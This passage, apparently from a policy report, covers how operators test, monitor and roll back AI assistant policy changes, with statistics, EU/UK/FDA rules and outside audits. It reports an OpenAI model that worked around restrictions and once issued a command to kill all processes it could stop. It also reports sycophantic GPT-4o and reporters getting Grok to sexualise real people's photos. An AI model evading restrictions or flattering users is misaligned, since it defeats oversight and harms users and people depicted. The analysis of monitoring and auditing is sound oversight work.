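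A significance test doesn't give the operator $p$, the probability that the change is harmful. Suppose one change in ten is harmful because it pushes wrong refusals over the margin, and the operator's check catches 80% of harmful changes and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 changes, the check flags 80 harmful ones and 45 harmless ones, so a flagged change has a 64% chance of being harmful. If only one change in a hundred is harmful, that chance is 14%. If stopping a harmless change is as bad as continuing with a harmful one, the operator should stop a flagged change in the first case and continue with it in the second.

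Conventional alarm levels don't account for these losses. *RESCUE* (2026) studies monitors that stop and reset a robot when it seems to be failing. One monitor, tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate, detected 88% of failures. Given the time each needless reset wasted, it would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. It therefore wasted more time than it saved, partly because it often detected failures too late to save much.

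The right alarm also depends on how quickly evidence arrives. At the 10% stage, the plan includes grading about 1,070 medicine replies a day from each version. With accurate labels, that is enough to detect a two-point rise in wrong refusals in about two days, but a one-point rise takes a week. If one medicine question in a thousand concerns an overdose, the new version answers about ten overdose questions a week. That is too few to estimate a useful failure rate, so a single confirmed failure has to trigger the alarm.

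Waiting for more evidence does more harm when more people have the change. A two-point rise causes about 29 extra wrong refusals a day at the 10% stage and 257 at the 90% stage, while the grading budget provides the same amount of evidence at both stages. If the results at 90% are worrying but unclear, the operator can reduce the rollout to 10% of users while it grades more replies.

Engineers who run large websites face similar choices. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* (SLOs are a service's reliability targets) judges alarms by how many are genuine, how many real problems they catch, how fast they go off, and how soon they stop once the problem is over. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* explains that no alarm can be perfect on all four measures. It recommends setting an allowance for failures and watching how fast the service uses it up.

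The new version gives 20,000 medicine replies in two weeks at 10%, so the one-point margin for the dosing line allows 200 extra wrong refusals, or about 14 a day. If the first day's sample implies 60 extra refusals a day, the allowance will run out in less than four days, so an alarm should go off at once. An excess of 20 a day would also use up the allowance early, but one day's sample can't reliably distinguish that from chance, so the operator needs a second alarm based on a whole week.

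Watching many metrics for harm also requires a stricter significance level for each. Schultzberg (2026) points out in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* that a decision to abandon an experiment needs a correction across all its metrics, because any one of them could cause a false alarm. With 20 independent metrics, a false-alarm rate of 0.25% for each keeps the overall rate at about 5%.

### Stopping, referring and watching

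Few alerts should stop a release automatically. *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021) warns that alerting on every statistically significant drop produces too many false alerts. It recommends alerting only on drops that are also large enough to matter, with an automatic shutdown for severe drops and an email for the rest.

*AgentX* describes a three-tier scheme for experiments on the Kuaishou video app. A severe deterioration blocks a change outright. A moderate one sends the change to a person, who can still approve it if the gain is large enough. The remaining metrics are only for observation and can't block or delay a change. The system uses same-day figures as a health check and complete daily data to determine significance.

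This scheme comes from recommender systems, which choose the videos or products each user sees, and part of it doesn't suit a health product. AgentX combines several business goals into one score, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. That is reasonable for viewing time and sales, but better answers about side effects can't make up for withheld advice after an overdose. The medicine operator should therefore keep severe harms out of any combined score.

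An automatic stop works best when the harm is serious and software can detect it quickly and reliably, as when a faulty filter starts blocking a fifth of all replies. Withheld emergency advice is also serious but harder to detect. At the 10% stage, the new version gives 10,000 medicine replies a week, and a grader with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 100 of them. A rule that stopped the release at the first flag would therefore end it within hours. The operator should send each flagged reply to a pharmacist immediately and roll back if the pharmacist confirms the failure.

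A person should also review the plan's scheduled check on wrong refusals, which calls for a rollback if the measured rise is more than one point. If the line raises wrong refusals by half a point, as forecast, the measured rise after two weeks would exceed one point only about once in 50 tests. If the true rise is two points, the check would almost never miss it. Metrics such as reply length need only monitoring, because they can help explain a result but a longer reply isn't harmful in itself.

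### Applying a decision rule to four outcomes

Schultzberg and colleagues describe Spotify's written rule for recommending whether to release a change. At least one target metric must improve significantly, every guardrail metric with a non-inferiority margin must pass its test, no metric may get significantly worse, and the checks on the experiment itself must pass. They argue that without an explicit rule, teams apply different standards and nobody can control the risk of a wrong decision.

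The table applies a similar rule to invented results for the medicine assistant. Changes are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. "No detectable effect" has two rows because it can mean two things.

| Outcome | Dosing advice | Wrong refusals | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target met, cost within margin | Down 1.0 (0.6 to 1.4) | Up 0.5 (0.2 to 0.8) | Keep |
| Target met, too many wrong refusals | Down 1.0 (0.6 to 1.4) | Up 2.0 (1.7 to 2.3) | Reverse and repair |
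| No detectable effect, enough data | No change (up 0.45 to down 0.45) | No change | Remove |
| No detectable effect, too little data | Down 0.3 (up 0.7 to down 1.3) | No change | Extend the test |
| Target met overall, worse in French | Down 1.0 overall; up 1.0 in French (0.3 to 1.7) | Up 0.5 (0.2 to 0.8) | Keep elsewhere; reverse and repair in French |

The operator should keep the line because the whole interval for dosing advice is better than the half-point minimum and the whole interval for wrong refusals is inside the one-point margin. Spotify's rule would block this release because wrong refusals are significantly worse than before. But the operator agreed in advance to accept a small rise in wrong refusals, so it should apply the test for significant worsening only to metrics without a margin.

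A team should also check that a change worked for the reason given in the plan. In one of AgentX's offline model experiments, accuracy improved slightly after the system added a component, but the training logs showed that the component had been almost inactive. The system didn't record the gain. A one-line repair made the component work and produced a gain about seven times as large.

**The change meets its target but causes too many wrong refusals.** At full release, the line would prevent about 1,000 replies with dosing advice a week and cause about 2,000 wrong refusals. The operator should apply the original margin to this test, because it set that margin before anyone had a result to defend. The change could still be worth it if bad dosing advice does more than twice as much harm as a wrong refusal, and the operator can set a wider margin for a future test and give its reasons.

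To repair the line, the operator should find out what the new wrong refusals have in common. If most are responses to questions about label information, adding an example of a permitted answer might help. The repaired line is a new policy change and has to start again at 10%.

If the operator detects no effect, they should first check that the line reached the model. If it did, the next step depends on the confidence interval. An interval from a 0.45-point rise to a 0.45-point fall rules out the half-point fall that would justify the line, so the operator should remove the line. An interval from a 0.7-point rise to a 1.3-point fall is consistent with both no effect and a fall that meets the target, so the operator needs more data.

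The interval matters just as much when a result is significant. Schultzberg compares two estimated improvements of 4.5%, one with an interval of 4.1% to 4.9% and the other 0.1% to 9.0%. Both are significant, but the true effect in the second case could be negligible. Small experiments that reach significance also tend to exaggerate the effect, because only an unusually large estimate can pass the test.

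**The change met its target overall but scored worse in French.** The plan listed languages as groups to compare, and the operator graded 5,000 extra French replies per version to check the French result. Before the operator acts, French-speaking pharmacists should read the flagged replies, in case the grader is wrongly flagging label information in French as personal advice. If the harm is real, the operator should turn the line off for French and keep it for other languages, because the better average doesn't help French speakers.

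AgentX is stricter when an experiment covers both of Kuaishou's apps, and it can't keep a change that breaches a cost limit on either one. Applying that rule to the medicine assistant would remove a working safeguard from everyone who asks in a language other than French. If French makes up 10% of medicine questions, a full reversal would prevent about 100 replies with dosing advice a week in French but cause about 1,100 in other languages. If the operator can't separate the languages, it should keep the line for now and treat the French repair as urgent.

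### When experts and numbers disagree

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts, then promised to let qualitative evidence block future launches. The announcement doesn't define how strong that evidence has to be, so when people disagree about a launch, the most senior people could still decide.

The operator should trust the numbers over an expert's judgement when they directly measure what the expert is worried about and the sample is large enough. If a pharmacist expects the dosing line to cause many more wrong refusals, but a well-checked test rules out a rise of more than half a point, the operator should go with the test. The operator should go with the expert when the concern is about something no metric covers, or when there is reason to think a metric counts the fault as an improvement. For example, user ratings are poor evidence against a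 complaint about flattery, because users may rate flattering answers highly.

To avoid deciding by seniority, the operator can let any reviewer pause a release for three working days by writing a specific objection. The reviewer has to attach example replies and describe a result that would show the concern to be wrong. Suppose a pharmacist thinks the new version gives vaguer answers about interactions between medicines. Other pharmacists could compare 200 pairs of replies without knowing which version wrote them. If they find the new reply vaguer in at least 120 pairs, the team has to repair the change. Chance alone would produce that result in only about one in 350 such tests.

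If nobody can test the objection within three days, the decision should depend on how serious the possible harm is. A credible risk of serious injury should hold the release at its current stage, but a concern about tone shouldn't. Pausing also delays any benefit from the change. If the dosing line works, keeping it at 10% of users for three days instead of expanding it to 50% would allow about 170 more replies with dosing advice. A record of which objections turned out to be right would show whether the pauses are worthwhile.

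### Rollback as a change with its own risks

A rollback restores an earlier version, but conditions may have changed since that version ran. Other prompt lines may now depend on the line the operator removes, and the provider may have retired the old model. The old version's faults also return. The medicine assistant would again give dosing advice in 2.0% of medicine replies, so a user who couldn't get dosing advice in the morning may get it in the afternoon.

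OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back gradually to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users got the old version back first and paying users were due to get it later. OpenAI's stopgap edit to the system prompt was also a policy change.

The operator should rehearse a rollback before release and time it. During a real rollback, it should track failed requests, the share of traffic still on the new version, and the target and cost metrics. If wrong refusals rose from 3.0% to 5.0% with the dosing line, they should return to about 3.0% without it. If they settle at 4.0%, the line probably wasn't the only cause. When the harm is mild, the operator can roll back randomly chosen groups one after another and compare them, but it should reverse a dangerous change for everyone at once.

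The table shows how long reversals took in the cases already described, using dates published by OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code length limits | April 16, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 4 days |
| GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | Rollback began April 28, 2025 | 4 days, plus about 24 hours to finish |
| Claude Code memory bug | March 26, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 15 days |
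| Claude Code lower default effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 34 days |
| Goblin metaphors in ChatGPT | November 2025, with GPT-5.1 | Mid-March 2026, when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality | About 4 months |

The delay greatly affects the total harm. A two-point rise in wrong refusals across all medicine questions would cause about 1,100 wrong refusals in 4 days and 9,700 in 34 days. The fastest reversals came when the problem was obvious to users or when, as with the length limits, the company was already investigating. The slowest involved a habit that seemed harmless at first. The table includes only cases that a company noticed and chose to explain, so the typical delay could be much longer.

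### Bringing back a paused system

A reversal can be temporary. In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had paused and then restored internal access to a model for long tasks. The model had sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task.

Besides turning the failures into tests, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions better. OpenAI's new monitor follows the whole task, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each one looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

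Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of past situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and kept monitoring. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

This is a sensible order, but the published evidence is thin. OpenAI gives no counts, and a replay of past failures can't show how well the safeguards handle new ones. The severity ratings are also open to question. One action the safeguards missed was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which did no damage only because it timed out.

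OpenAI deliberately made the first safeguards too cautious and later tuned them to interrupt less. That fits the formula for alarm levels, because a false alarm only briefly interrupts a user, while a miss could be serious. The medicine operator could do the same with its repaired dosing line. It would expand its regression set with the questions the first version wrongly refused, also test the repair on new questions, and return to the 10% stage with a lower alarm level than before.

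### Why effects fade or grow

An effect can fade because users learn to get around a rule. Suppose the dosing line first cuts dosing advice from 2.0% to 1.0%, but after 90 days the rate is back up to 1.6%. If the holdback group is still at 2.0%, the effect has shrunk to 0.4 points, below the half-point minimum. If the holdback group has risen to 2.6%, the line still lowers the rate by 1.0 point, and the rate rose because users' questions changed.

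A new model can also change the effect. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, notes that Anthropic updated Claude's system prompt when it released the newer model, ten weeks after its predecessor. At that pace, a 90-day check would measure a different model from the one in the original test. The operator should therefore keep its 30-day and 90-day checks and also replay recent questions with and without the dosing line before it changes models.

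A new model can also bring back a problem that seemed to be over. Mentions of goblins fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality and rose again with GPT-5.5. An operator that had stopped counting after the fall would have missed the increase.

Later prompt lines can also strengthen or weaken the effect of an earlier one. Whenever the medicine operator adds another line about medicines, it should test the new line and the earlier one together and separately, as it did with the dosing and referral lines.

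Every rule should also have a date for a removal test, perhaps six months after full release. The operator can remove a minor rule, such as one about style, unless the test shows that it still helps, but should keep a safety rule unless the test shows that removing it is safe. If 1.0% of replies give dosing advice with the rule in place, the operator needs about 6,200 replies per version to show that removing it wouldn't raise the rate by half a percentage point, and more if the grader makes mistakes or the same users appear repeatedly. The operator should test rules with the same purpose together.

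When the operator removes a rule, it should record why. AgentX stores the cause of each failed experiment so that it doesn't try the same thing again. Without such a record, someone who a year later finds a reply with dosing advice may restore the rule.

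## Legal duties and checks by outsiders

Some operators must by law monitor their systems or assess the risk of a change before making it. Regulators, journalists and users can also check some changes from outside. The rules below come from the European Union and the United Kingdom, and none requires an operator to measure the effect of every change on live traffic.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Does it ask for the effect of a single change? |
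|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Nothing in particular; the duty is continuous | No, only for general monitoring |
| EU AI Act, substantial modification | Whoever modifies a high-risk system | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Indirectly, through a new assessment of the system |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most advanced general-purpose models | A change that undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable | Yes, but only for very large risks |
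| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | A new function likely to have a critical impact on risks | Yes, as a forecast of risk |
| UK Online Safety Act | Search services and services where users share content | Any significant change to design or operation | Yes, as a forecast of risk |

### The EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, to check that it still complies with the Act. Each provider must write a post-market monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. A dashboard of weekly rates could arguably meet the duty to collect and analyse data without separating the effect of a policy change from that of a shift in traffic.

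A system is high-risk if it serves one of the purposes that the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants, or if it is a product or safety component that needs a third-party safety assessment under other EU law. The medicine assistant might qualify if it were a medical device that needed such an assessment, but an assistant that only repeats label information probably wouldn't.

The original Act required the European Commission to set a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2, 2026. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission then proposed dropping the harmonised plan. The final law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), requires guidance that includes a template by September 2, 2027. The main requirements for high-risk systems start on December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2, 2028 for regulated products, so providers in the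 first group may have only three months to use the template.

The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* reads the law as applying the monitoring duty to some regulated products from August 2, 2026. But the provisions that define a high-risk system, and the requirements a provider would check the system against, don't apply until the later dates, so it's unclear what the duty means in practice before then.

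The Act's rule on substantial modification comes closer to addressing a single change. A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the system's original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system needs a new assessment. To know whether a change affects compliance, the provider has to compare the system with and without it, although the Act doesn't prescribe a method.

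Policy changes can qualify. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a research centre whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft, lists system prompts that unlock new capabilities, replaced guardrails and altered safety thresholds among the changes that regulators should consider. In one example, the user of a recruitment tool lowers the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. No code or training data has changed, but the tool may now treat applicants differently. CERRE wants official guidance on which changes qualify, because the legal text doesn't settle such cases.

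Assessing one system at a time can also miss the harm. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score the risk of surgery, and a second system uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient's condition. The first vendor retrains its system, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on, so its alarms may get worse even though its vendor has not changed it. Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems "where relevant", which gives the second vendor a reason to ask the first vendor for notice of updates.

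An operator that rents its model has a similar problem, and the Omnibus helps a little. Suppliers of models used in high-risk systems must agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. An operator could use that agreement to demand notice before the model changes.

The Act's most direct demand for evidence about a safeguard concerns sexual images. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly create intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council explain in the law's preamble that adequate safeguards "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. To show that a new filter does this, a provider needs failure rates with and without the filter, including on attempts to get round it.

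### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2, 2025. The European Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer can show compliance by following a voluntary code or, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, by other adequate means.

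The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. The chapter deals with "systemic" risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so a rule about dosing advice would normally fall outside it.

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer has to write a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and includes the system prompt. If a deliberate change, such as further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer, would materially undermine that explanation, the developer has to repeat the full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. The updated report needs a changelog that states what changed in the report and why.

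The code requires developers to assess a change before release only if it may increase severe risks. If a change made a model refuse far more harmless biology questions, the developer wouldn't have to measure that effect. The code also asks developers to compare risks with and without the safeguards, but this estimates the combined effect of all the safeguards, so a useless filter could go unnoticed beside a good one.

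### The Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess their risks at least once a year, and before they deploy functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content and harm to public health, minors and fundamental rights. The duty doesn't apply to the medicine assistant, which gives fewer than 9 million replies a month and so can't reach the threshold of 45 million monthly users.

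The UK Online Safety Act has a lower threshold. Before a service makes a significant change to any aspect of its design or operation, it must assess how the change would affect the risk of illegal content. Services that children are likely to use have a similar duty for content harmful to children. Of all these rules, this duty is the closest to the pre-release half of a monitoring plan. However, the Act as passed in 2023 covers search services and services where users encounter one another's content, so a chatbot that neither provides search nor shows users each other's content could fall outside it.

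Both laws require operators to assess a change before releasing it. An operator could write a careful assessment, release the change and never find out whether the assessment was right. In January 2026, the Commission and the UK regulator Ofcom each opened an investigation under these laws into the social network X over its chatbot Grok. Both regulators asked whether X had assessed the risks before it changed its service.

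### The FDA's change-control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed method for approving changes in advance. Normally the maker of a medical device needs the agency's permission before it sells a significantly changed version. A law of December 2022 lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The agency's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts.

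In the description of modifications, the maker lists each change it expects to make and the performance it expects afterwards. For software that finds fractures in X-rays, one entry might be retraining the model to work with a new brand of scanner. The maker also states whether updates are automatic and whether every hospital gets the same one. The FDA recommends listing only a few changes, each specific enough to test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

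**Modification protocol.** This part explains how the maker will develop and test each change. It covers four things:

1. how the maker will collect data and keep test data separate from training data;
2. how it will retrain the model, and which parts may change;
3. which tests the new version has to pass, with pass marks fixed in advance, and what happens if it fails;
4. how the update will reach users, what the maker will tell them, and how it will monitor the device afterwards.

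In the impact assessment, the maker compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits against the risks, and explains how the protocol controls those risks. The maker also considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is.

Together, these parts require the maker to predict the effect of a single change, test for it and reject an update that fails. None of the European rules is as clear about requiring a maker to measure the effect of a single change.

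### How far the plan carries over to a chatbot

The medicine operator could write a similar plan for edits it makes repeatedly. It might describe one kind of edit as "add or reword an example of a permitted answer about label information". The protocol would require replaying 10,000 past questions, with limits on dosing advice and wrong refusals. An edit that passed could go live the same day.

But most important prompt changes aren't predictable in this way. The operator wrote the dosing line because a pharmacist had found replies that nobody expected, so no earlier plan could have listed it. A description broad enough to cover it, such as "improve the safety of medicine answers", would be too vague to test. The EU's rules give providers a similar reason to write broad descriptions, because planned changes don't count as substantial modifications. CERRE points out that providers therefore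 have a strategic choice about how broadly to define their original assessment.

A prompt edit can also affect more than a typical device update. Fracture software does one job, and a fixed set of X-rays can test most of it. A sentence in a system prompt can change replies on any subject, as Anthropic found when its length limits lowered coding quality. The protocol would therefore have to include a search for side effects, which takes more time and can't have a simple pass mark.

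Weekly changes also leave no time for a two-week live test like the one in the dosing plan, so the operator would have to rely on replay.

Small losses can also accumulate, as the goblin metaphors did. If each weekly edit raises the rate of wrong refusals by 0.2 percentage points, every edit passes a test with a one-point margin, but the total rise after six weeks is 1.2 points. The FDA's question about combined effects is a reason to include an older version in each test.

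The three-part plan is therefore a good template for narrow, recurring edits. A new rule of behaviour still needs its own monitoring plan, and an operator that rents a model cannot use a plan to authorise in advance what the provider will do.

### How outsiders detect a change

People without access to an operator's logs can still test its AI system by sending it prompts. The simplest method is to repeat a fixed set of prompts on a schedule, as Dai and colleagues did when they found that GPT-4.1 was refusing more often on one topic. This shows how behaviour changed on those prompts but misses changes elsewhere.

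A more general test asks whether an interface still serves the same model. The outsider sends the same prompts many times on two dates and measures how similar the replies are. With $\bar s_{11}$ and $\bar s_{22}$ as the average similarity between replies from the same date, and $\bar s_{12}$ as the average similarity between replies from different dates, the distance is

$$D = \bar s_{11} + \bar s_{22} - 2\,\bar s_{12}.$$

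If nothing has changed, replies from different dates should be about as similar as replies from the same date, and $D$ should be close to zero. To test whether $D$ is larger than chance would explain, the outsider randomly shuffles the dates among the replies to each prompt, recalculates $D$, and repeats this a thousand times. If fewer than 50 of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

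Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used a test of this family in *Model Equality Testing* to check companies that host Meta's open Llama models. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the alterations they tried, such as compressing the model to save memory. They then compared 31 commercial interfaces with the original models and found that 11 gave measurably different output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses an even cheaper signal, the score that a model assigns to a single word of output, but only some providers reveal those scores.

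These tests detect a difference but don't show whether it matters. A harmless change of wording could trigger an alarm, and the tests would miss a new refusal on a subject the test prompts don't cover. Someone who ran the test every day at the 5% level would get about 18 false alarms a year. In a consumer app, a changed result could come from the model, the system prompt, the routing or a stored memory.

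Published prompt histories help separate these causes. Anthropic and xAI have published system prompts for their chatbots. If the model is also available to developers, an outsider can run the old and new prompts on the same questions, perhaps taken from WildChat, and measure how the answers differ. This reproduces the operator's removal test without access to private data. But a published prompt may leave out tool definitions, filters and routing, and outsiders usually can't confirm that the deployed system uses it.

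### Retesting Grok's image restrictions

When a company announces a fix, outsiders can check whether the fault still occurs. After users made large numbers of sexualised images of real people with Grok, X announced in January 2026 that the Grok account on its network would no longer edit photos to put real people in revealing clothing.

Reuters reporters tested the restrictions in two rounds that month. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another wearing clothes, and told the Grok chatbot that the person in the picture hadn't consented. In both rounds, the chatbot still produced sexualised images in response to most of their prompts. The public Grok account had meanwhile become much more restrictive, so the result depended on where the user asked.

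A few dozen successes are enough to show that the restrictions were incomplete, but they are weak evidence about how much the restrictions helped, because the reporters had no matching test from before the announcement. Small rounds also make progress hard to measure. With 50 prompts in each round, a fall in the success rate from 80% to 65% could be due to chance.

In a better retest, the tester would run each original prompt several times through the public account, the app and the website before the fix, then repeat the whole set afterwards. The retest should also include new wordings, in case the company has blocked only the reported ones, and harmless edits, such as changing the colour of a coat, to check whether the system now refuses harmless requests. Even if none of 100 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be 3%, which would mean 3,000 images from 100,000 attempts.

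Such tests will matter more once the EU's ban takes effect in December. The ban depends partly on whether a prohibited image is a "reproducible outcome", and a small test can help show whether it is. Testers should use pictures of consenting adults, as the reporters did, and leave tests involving children to people with legal authority to run them.

### ChatGPT's safety routing in September 2025

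Users can notice a change even when the operator doesn't tell them when it affects them. In September 2025, people who had chosen a particular model in ChatGPT, often GPT-4o, found that a different model answered some of their messages. They identified one called "gpt-5-chat-safety" and apparently a second for requests that might be illegal. The Decoder describes one user's technical review, which found that harmless emotional or personal prompts often triggered the switch, as did questions about the model's own persona.

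Paying subscribers were especially angry. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that they couldn't turn the routing off and that it wasn't clear when a switch had happened. One complained of "silent overrides".

OpenAI had announced earlier that month that it would reroute conversations in cases of acute distress. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing a system that covered a wider category, "sensitive and emotional topics". The system could move these to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with extra care. It decided whether to switch models separately for each message, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked.

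OpenAI confirmed the switching that users had reported. The users' examples couldn't show how often harmless messages triggered it, because people who had noticed a switch were more likely to post about it. A fairer test would have been to choose several hundred ordinary personal messages before anyone knew how ChatGPT would treat them, then send each one several times. Outsiders also couldn't measure the benefit, which depended on what happened to people in distress.

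OpenAI could have answered much of this by reporting the share of routed messages that didn't need special care and the change in undesired replies to those that did, but Turley's statement included neither figure. Telling users about the routing only when they asked was also weak notice, because the routing could differ from one message to the next and most people had no reason to ask.

### Publishing the result of each change

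The routing case is a good argument for publishing results. Outsiders can find examples of a fault, but only the operator knows how many conversations it affects. Publication would also let other operators learn from failures. For instance, a team that plans to put a word limit in a coding agent's prompt can learn of the risk from Anthropic's account of its length limits. A company that regularly publishes its results will also find it harder to reveal only the successes.

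A useful record can be short. For the dosing line, it could give the new text and its release date, then report that dosing advice fell by 1.0 percentage point (95% interval 0.6 to 1.4) and wrong refusals rose by 0.5 points (0.2 to 0.8). It should also give the number of graded replies, the grader's error rates and the type of comparison, so that readers could judge the result instead of taking "65% fewer" on trust.

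Results like these pose little privacy risk, because a rate over thousands of replies reveals almost nothing about any one person. Results for small groups are riskier. If a clinic's assistant handled three overdose questions in a month, even a count could point to a patient. The operator can leave out groups below a minimum size, as Anthropic's Clio does. Measuring effects by ethnicity or state of health is a separate problem, because the operator first has to process that information. The Omnibus allows this for detecting bias, but only when other data isn't enough, and the operator has to delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

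The security objection is stronger. An exact filter threshold, or a list of prompts that still get through, would help an attacker. An overall miss rate would help much less, and delaying publication gives the operator time to repair the fault. The European Commission's code lets a signatory delay publication by independent evaluators for up to 30 business days after it learns of their findings, or longer if disclosure would materially increase a systemic risk.

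Operators could also game the figures by choosing easy metrics or by training a model on the prompts that outsiders use. Committing to the metric before release deals with the first problem, and keeping some test prompts private helps with the second. The code also bars signatories from training on evaluators' test runs without permission. An operator that must publish every harm it finds also has a reason to stop looking. A publication rule should therefore require operators to measure certain things, such as wrong refusals for every new safety rule, and not just to publish whatever data they already have.

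For a product that changes almost daily, a dated line in a public changelog is enough for most small edits, but a new safety rule or a change in routing deserves published measurements. Some details can go only to a regulator. Signatories to the EU code already give their model reports to the Commission's AI Office, usually without redactions. Similarly, a health regulator could hold the full results for the dosing line, including those for subsets of the data too small to publish, while users see the main rates and their margins of error.
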